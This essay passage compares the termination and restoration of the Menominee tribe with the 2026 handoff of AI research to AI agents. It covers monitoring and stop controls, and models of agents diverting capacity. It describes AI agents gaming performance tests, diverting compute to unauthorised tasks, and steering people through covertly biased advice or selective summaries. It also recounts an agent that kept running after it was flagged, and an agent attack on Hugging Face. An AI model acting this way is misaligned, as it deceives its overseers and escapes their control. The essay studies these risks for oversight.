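In the 1950s Congress set out to end this relationship. *House Concurrent Resolution 108* (1953) declared that Indians should be subject to the same laws, and have the same privileges and responsibilities, as other citizens "as rapidly as possible". The policy, known as termination, ended a tribe's federal recognition, its federal services and the trust status that protected its land. The National Archives' *Bureau of Indian Affairs Records* counts 60 termination proceedings between 1953 and 1970 and reports that tribes gave up over three million acres. One law could cover many tribes, and about 109 lost recognition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

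The Menominee were an early target because they seemed prosperous. They had a sawmill, a hospital, power plants and more than $10 million in federal accounts. A family paid $38 a year for complete medical care and nothing for electricity. In 1953 the tribe reimbursed all but $59,000 of federal spending on the reservation. But *The Menominee Indians* (Herzberg, 1978) calls this prosperity more apparent than real, because it depended on exemptions from taxes and state licensing rules. The Menominee ran their enclave well, but Congress could change the conditions it depended on.

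Herzberg describes how Congress obtained the Menominee's consent to termination. The tribe had won an $8.5 million legal settlement and needed a law to distribute part of it to members. Senator Arthur Watkins turned the distribution bill into a termination bill, then visited the reservation and told the Menominee that termination was inevitable and that they should cooperate if they wanted their money. A small number voted to accept termination in principle. Within a month the tribe voted to withdraw its support, but Watkins kept telling Congress that the Menominee had agreed.

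In April 1954, the Menominee tribe's own lawyer argued that state courts would soon have jurisdiction over the reservation anyway, so members might as well accept it now. Members voted 78 to 11 to accept it, and Congress changed the law four months later. In October they voted 70 to 0 to undo the decision, but Congress ignored them. People who hear that AI will inevitably take over some decision may be tempted to hand it over early for the same reason. The Menominee's experience suggests that they should first find out whether anyone would be obliged to honor a later change of mind.

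Termination took full effect in 1961. The Menominee had spent more than $300,000 trying to bring their hospital up to state standards, but the federal government refused to pay the last $50,000 and the hospital closed. A tuberculosis epidemic followed. The tribe's sawmill, which had provided jobs for anyone who needed one, now owed taxes and had to make a profit, and its managers laid off a third of the workers. By 1972, 25.7% of workers in the new Menominee County were unemployed, compared with 5.2% in Wisconsin as a whole. The tribe's cash reserves had fallen to $58,795, although several million dollars of the original reserves had gone to members.

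### Ownership without control

The Menominee still nominally owned their forest and mill. A company called Menominee Enterprises took over the tribe's property, and each member received a bond and an interest in 100 shares. But trustees held the shares, and members could vote only on who the trustees were. A bank voted on behalf of children and of adults whom officials considered incompetent, which at first gave it control of nearly 41% of the votes.

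The company's rules required the holders of two thirds of the shares to approve any sale of land. The trustees interpreted this as requiring only their own vote. They went ahead with a plan to create an artificial lake and sell 2,600 building plots around it, mostly to outsiders. A majority of the Menominee who voted wanted to abolish the trust, but the bank cast its block of votes to keep it.

The Menominee's property rights remained valid and they legally owned the company, but other people interpreted its rules and cast many of its votes. Some human owners of AI-run firms could end up in the same position. Some Menominee also lost their bonds because they were poor. Between 1963 and 1971, families that needed welfare often had to assign their bonds to the state or use them as security. Members of the Klamath tribe in Oregon could take their share of the tribe's assets individually or leave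 it under common management. Most of those who took individual shares soon lost them.

### How the Menominee recovered

The Menominee kept one important right after termination, the right to hunt and fish. Wisconsin had begun prosecuting Menominee hunters under its game laws, arguing that the Termination Act had ended the tribe's special rights. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Menominee Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1968). An 1854 treaty had granted the reservation "to be held as Indian lands are held", and the majority concluded that this included hunting and fishing. Congress could cancel those rights, but the justices refused to assume that it had done so without saying so explicitly, especially as the government might then have owed compensation.

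Getting the rest back took a political campaign. Menominee activists, including the social worker Ada Deer, organised against the land sales and then for the return of their tribal status. In the Newberry Library's *Menominee Restoration*, participants recall a march to the state capital with members of other tribes and migrant workers, and help from the National Congress of American Indians and lawyers at the Native American Rights Fund. Vine Deloria, a Standing Rock Sioux writer and scholar, came to encourage them, and when people said that nobody could put a broken egg back together, he answered that the Menominee could still make a very good omelette.

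The Menominee also benefited when Wayne Aspinall lost his seat in Congress, in an election in which they had no vote. Aspinall, a Colorado congressman, chaired the House committee responsible for Indian affairs, and Deer could not get a meeting with him. According to iiab.live's *Ada Deer*, she built up publicity and support after his defeat. President Nixon had already rejected the termination policy in 1970, and in December 1973 he signed a law that restored the Menominee's recognition and all the rights that termination had taken from them.

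The policy's supporters had promised that it would save money and make tribes independent, and its failure to do either probably helped. The Menominee and their county received more than $20 million in federal and state aid between 1954 and 1973, or about $1 million a year. Even the Bureau of Indian Affairs (1974), which had helped to plan the withdrawal, called termination a disaster for the tribe.

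The tribe recovered most of its land. After restoration, the Bureau of Indian Affairs reported that it owned 8,000 fewer acres than the 234,000 it had owned when termination proceedings began. The government took the land back into trust in 1975. The tribe managed it, and the Secretary of the Interior remained responsible as trustee. In the Bureau's *Menominee Land Restored to Reservation Status* (1975), Deer described the arrangement as "Federal protection without Federal domination". The arrangement gave the Menominee far more authority over their own affairs, but Congress kept the power to terminate the tribe's federal status, which it had used in 1954.

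### A right in Canada's constitution

Canada gives Indigenous nations somewhat firmer protection. Since 1982 its constitution has recognised Aboriginal and treaty rights, so Parliament can't abolish them with an ordinary law. The Tsilhqot'in Nation in British Columbia relied on this protection after the province licensed a company to log land the nation had never given up by treaty. In 2014, after about 25 years of litigation, the Supreme Court of Canada recognised the nation's title to more than 1,700 square kilometres.

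The Tsilhqot'in can now decide how people use that land and keep the income from it. To use it without their consent, a government has to show a compelling public purpose and meet its legal duties to the nation. A judge might still side with the government, but officials have to justify themselves in a way that Watkins never did. The land makes up about 0.2% of British Columbia, and the Tsilhqot'in's title gives them no say over forestry in the rest of the province.

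### Influence beyond the community

Self-government gave the Menominee little influence over the United States, but their campaign changed national policy towards tribes. Deer later ran for Congress and lost, and in 1993 President Clinton put her in charge of federal Indian affairs. Abourezk reports that in this job she approved the recognition of hundreds of Alaska tribes. Her influence over the lives of people far from Wisconsin came from a federal post that depended on a president's choice.

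Alaska Natives had earlier gained influence because their unsettled land claims stood in the way of a pipeline from the state's northern oilfields. In a 1971 settlement, they gave up claims to over 360 million acres for $962.5 million and about 45 million acres. They kept about an eighth of the land, far more than the Menominee had kept in the 19th century. But much of it went to new for-profit corporations that generally can't run courts or police forces, and many people saw the settlement as another form of termination. Alaska Natives had used their influence to obtain property, but hundreds of their tribes didn't gain recognition as governments until more than twenty years later.

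### Would humans have the same help?

A treaty protected Menominee hunters 114 years after their ancestors signed it. This is a hopeful precedent for people who want to write guarantees for humans into law while humans can still bargain. But the treaty helped because the United States had courts that sometimes ruled against the government, and the government obeyed them. If AI systems came to run both the courts and the government, an old guarantee would protect people only if those systems had some reason to honour it.

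Votes might not be enough either. The Menominee had only 3,270 enrolled members in 1954, so they had to persuade many other people. Humans will be far more numerous, but if AI systems make the decisions that elected politicians announce, even billions of voters will need allies among the AI systems. Other tribes had a clear reason to march with the Menominee, since Congress might have terminated them next. This gives some support to Guive Assadi's argument that AI systems would defend human property for fear of losing their own. But most members of Congress had no such fear, so the Menominee needed them to be open to the idea that the policy was unjust, or at least a waste of money.

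That openness may be the hardest thing to reproduce. Supporters of termination spoke of freedom and equality, and the Menominee could appeal to the same ideals to show what the policy had done to them. They were also US citizens, and the people they had to persuade could imagine losing a hospital or a home. Nobody knows whether AI systems would care about such losses once humans had little to offer them. If poor humans cost AI-run firms nothing, a failed policy will not create the financial pressure that termination did.

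The Menominee also recovered quickly. Only twelve years passed between the end of their reservation and the law that restored their status, so many adults still remembered how the tribe had governed itself, and outsiders had bought only a small part of the forest. Even so, children born after June 1954 had grown up without official membership, and some young people had left for the cities. If humans tried to take back authority after sixty years of AI management, few would ever have exercised that authority.

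## Who decides at the leading AI companies in 2026

The Menominee lost their authority through an act of Congress, but people can also lose authority over an organisation without any change in the law. Humans own the leading AI companies, sit on their boards and sign off their products, but AI systems now do much of the work of building the next AI systems. Whether humans still run these companies depends on who makes the important decisions, which can't be determined from share registers or signatures.

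### What the companies have handed over

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compile what the companies have disclosed. The report comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and the software that monitors them. "Handoff" means the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The report divides handoff into doing the work, reviewing the work, and making decisions.

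Companies have handed most of the work itself over to AI. As of November 2026, Anthropic's AI system, Claude, was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes ways to track this change. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and workplace messages, Claude investigated how people and AI did them, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind of task was. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.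 Because an AI system estimated AI's share of the work, outsiders have good reason to check the figure.

In formal safety reviews, people see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that staff read roughly one in every one to two million transcripts overall. At OpenAI the figure is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. These figures leave out ordinary supervision, such as a researcher reading the code an agent has just written for them, so people probably see considerably more of the agents' work than this.

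Companies have handed over decision-making to AI less than any other part of their work. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to change soon. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction.

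Their summary goes further, taking the 26% figure to mean that agents increasingly make important decisions, such as safety assessments. The body of their report doesn't support this. When Claude "leads" a task, a person still requests the work, supervises and corrects it, and approves the result.

Companies are still under pressure to delegate more. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If a project takes 100 hours and 80 of them are waiting, doubling the AI's speed saves 10 hours, while halving the wait saves 40. Some of the waiting may occur because one researcher keeps five sessions open and attends to them in turn. Even so, the faster the agents become, the more a company can gain by asking people less often.

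### Who can approve a release or stop a system

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, people make the final decisions about safeguards. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework also commits OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) points out that this commitment is voluntary, although EU law requires leading AI companies to adopt some policy of the kind. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

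OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

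A person still has to give the order to stop an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. If people spent most of that time working out what was happening, a faster way to shut the agent down would have saved little of it.

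OpenAI's leaders paused some of the company's work in August 2026, which shows that they can stop at least part of it. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. The pause is better evidence of human control than any policy document, because it delayed the company in a race with its rivals. It doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders could stop everything, or that they would notice every reason to stop.

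It is less clear which decisions will stay with people. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve "certain decisions" as AI takes on more research, but hasn't said which ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that an AI system able to build its own successor without people may arrive before most institutions are ready.

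### Approval without judgement

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone who approves proposals has formal authority, but whoever prepares them often has real authority.

Suppose AI agents run 400 tests on a new model, choose 20 to report, and write a four-page summary recommending its release. Three executives read the summary and approve the release. They could have refused, but everything they know about the model came from the agents. If the executives refuse only when the summary looks bad, the agents can decide whether the model is released by choosing what the summary includes.

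Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which each participant had an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't report how many people would have chosen it without advice, so it is unclear how much of the 86% was due to the agent. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that a person who signs off on a decision actually made it.

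Ownership is an even weaker guide to who decides, because shareholders could keep their whole stake while every decision inside the company moved to AI. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compares an owner in that position to a "useless head of state".

### Measuring who decides

One measure is how often people overrule AI recommendations, but that rate alone is ambiguous. A committee that approves 98% of proposals may be careless, or the proposals may be good. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays.

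The test also has to count the good proposals that people reject. Suppose a company plants 20 flawed proposals among 80 sound ones. A committee that tosses a coin uses no judgement and rejects about half of each, or 10 flawed proposals and 40 sound ones. A committee that rejects 18 flawed proposals (90%) and 4 sound ones (5%) is clearly using its own judgement. No company has published a test like this of the people who review its agents' work. Reviewers would probably do better on the test than in their normal work, since people pay more attention when they suspect a test.

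A company could also test whether its decision-makers understand the alternatives by having them write down, before they see the AI's recommendation, the strongest case for each option and what evidence would change their minds. This becomes harder as agents produce more. When OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the agents generated enough text in 88 hours to take one person about 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. People could still rely on the result because a computer had checked the proof, but no comparable check exists for whether a model is safe to release.

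It also matters whether the company could run without the AI, because a company that can't function without its agents will find it hard to overrule them about anything important. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would lose 85% of its research effort by switching its agents off. That comparison is crude, but output would certainly fall. A drill with the agents switched off would show whether the staff could still train, test and shut down a model by themselves.

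These measures can also weaken together. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that repeated approval requests make people less attentive and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise.

Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted metrics track the erosion of human decision-making. Duvenaud said in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud thought this would be very hard, because it requires defining what a group of people wants and estimating what would have happened if they had wanted something else.

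The index doesn't seem to have appeared. In July 2026 Metaculus listed indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment. A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. These can show that AI is doing more, which doesn't by itself mean that people are deciding less.

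### When competition fails to keep AI on task

If AI agents inside a company spend its computing power on something the owners don't want, the company earns less, so competition might punish the agents. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models when competition does this.

The model has many identical firms, all owned by humans. Each has one unit of AI capacity, which an AI agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task. The unauthorised task might be passing a performance test without solving the problem it was meant to measure. The agent wants both a profit for the firm and a high score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of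 everyone's output. Pinter's example of such harm is the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

An agent that diverts some capacity keeps going until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would take from expected profit. With the numbers in one of Pinter's illustrations, that happens when

m × 0.2 × a^(−0.8) = 0.023 ÷ (0.1 + b).

The left side is the expected profit from a little more useful work, and the right side is the gain in score from a little more diversion. Here m is the fraction of income that people expect to keep after allowing for disaster. A disaster has probability 1 − e^(−5b) and destroys 99% of output, so m = 1 − 0.99 × (1 − e^(−5b)).

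Three different levels of diversion satisfy these equations:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster | Average income people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | about 66% | 1.5% |

The last two columns compare each outcome with an economy in which agents divert nothing. In the bottom row, humans own every firm and receive all the wages and profits, yet AI agents use nearly nine tenths of the computing capacity on work no owner asked for.

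Prices restrain the agents somewhat. When agents divert more, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable. Between the top and bottom rows, the extra output from a little more useful work rises about fivefold, but the fraction of income that people expect to keep falls nearly 40-fold. This doesn't lower the agent's score, because the agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's income tomorrow. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive to the agents when the owners need it most.

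The outcome depends on what the agents expect one another to do. When diversion is near 3%, agents that expect it to rise by one percentage point divert about 0.6 points more, so a small disturbance dies away. Near 35%, they divert about 1.4 points more, so the disturbance grows. If agents expected the latest level of diversion to continue, an economy pushed above 35% would drift towards 87%. Pinter doesn't claim that real expectations would adjust this way.

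Competition does much better when disasters are less severe. If a disaster destroyed half of output instead of 99%, agents in this example would divert about 2%, and no other outcome would be possible. The feedback also disappears if a disaster reduces an agent's score by the same proportion as its profits. If the weight agents put on their score fell from 0.023 to below about 0.017, they would divert nothing, because a higher score would never be worth the lost profit.

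No single owner has enough reason to prevent the disaster, because an owner who restrains an agent gets the extra output but shares the reduction in risk with everyone else. In the version of the model with one industry, owners therefore buy too much AI capacity, and in one of Pinter's examples people would be best off with about 14% less. A general tax on AI could still be a mistake, because with two industries, more AI in one can make the other's product scarce and valuable enough to draw the second industry's agents back to useful work.

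If every firm checks its agents more closely, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the improvement. Pinter finds that shifting a little spending from AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off.

OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain their AI systems, so the assumption that owners can't change their agents' goals fits them less well than it fits a bank or factory that rents a system. Many firms also rent the same few models. When Pinter assumes that one AI controls many firms, diversion may rise or fall, because the controller benefits from the lower wages that diversion causes but also gives more weight to the risk to its own firms.

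Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible ones, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is only weakly reassuring, because the answers were guesses and adverse scenarios implied much larger losses.

### Could supervision give people more influence?

A more optimistic reading of all this evidence is that people can gain influence even as their share of the choices falls. An architect who lays no bricks has more influence over a city than a bricklayer. Suppose a researcher used to make all 50 choices in a small experiment and now makes three choices in a project where agents make 3,000. The researcher's share has fallen from 100% to 0.1%. But if those three choices settle what the project is for, and the agents carry them out faithfully, the researcher has more influence on the world than before.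 The Anthropic project in which a person set only the direction could be an example.

Employees elsewhere are moving into similar roles. According to EconoTimes, an April 2026 study by MIT's Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future looked at more than 20 companies in four industry groups. Where these companies had introduced AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. These findings fit either reading, because a supervisor may direct a machine or merely watch it.

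Even if the optimistic reading is right, it applies only to the people who direct the work. If ten researchers can direct the work of a thousand, those ten gain influence, and the other 990 may lose theirs. Total human influence might stay the same but be concentrated in fewer and fewer people.

An experiment could help separate the two readings. A company could give the same agents and the same 100 decisions to two managers with different priorities, and count how many decisions differed. It could then keep the manager the same and change the AI system. If changing the manager altered 40 decisions and changing the AI altered five, the manager would be doing most of the deciding. The reverse result would mean the AI was. The trial with the secretly instructed agents covers half of this experiment, and its result favours the pessimistic reading, at least for people who don't know that their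 adviser has a preference. OpenAI's August pause supports the other reading for the largest decisions.

Repeating the tests as each person takes on more agents would also help. If supervision multiplies human influence, reviewers who direct 60 agents instead of six should still catch most planted flaws and be able to explain what they turned down. If they catch fewer flaws each year while approving more work, their influence is shrinking, even if they get more senior job titles.

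Outsiders would have to run these tests or at least check them, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its executives are rubber-stamping decisions. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that the published version of the most extensive outside assessment so far, which METR carried out at Anthropic, omits most of the decisive evidence. They also report that the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, which leaves a year or two to record how well people make decisions before then.
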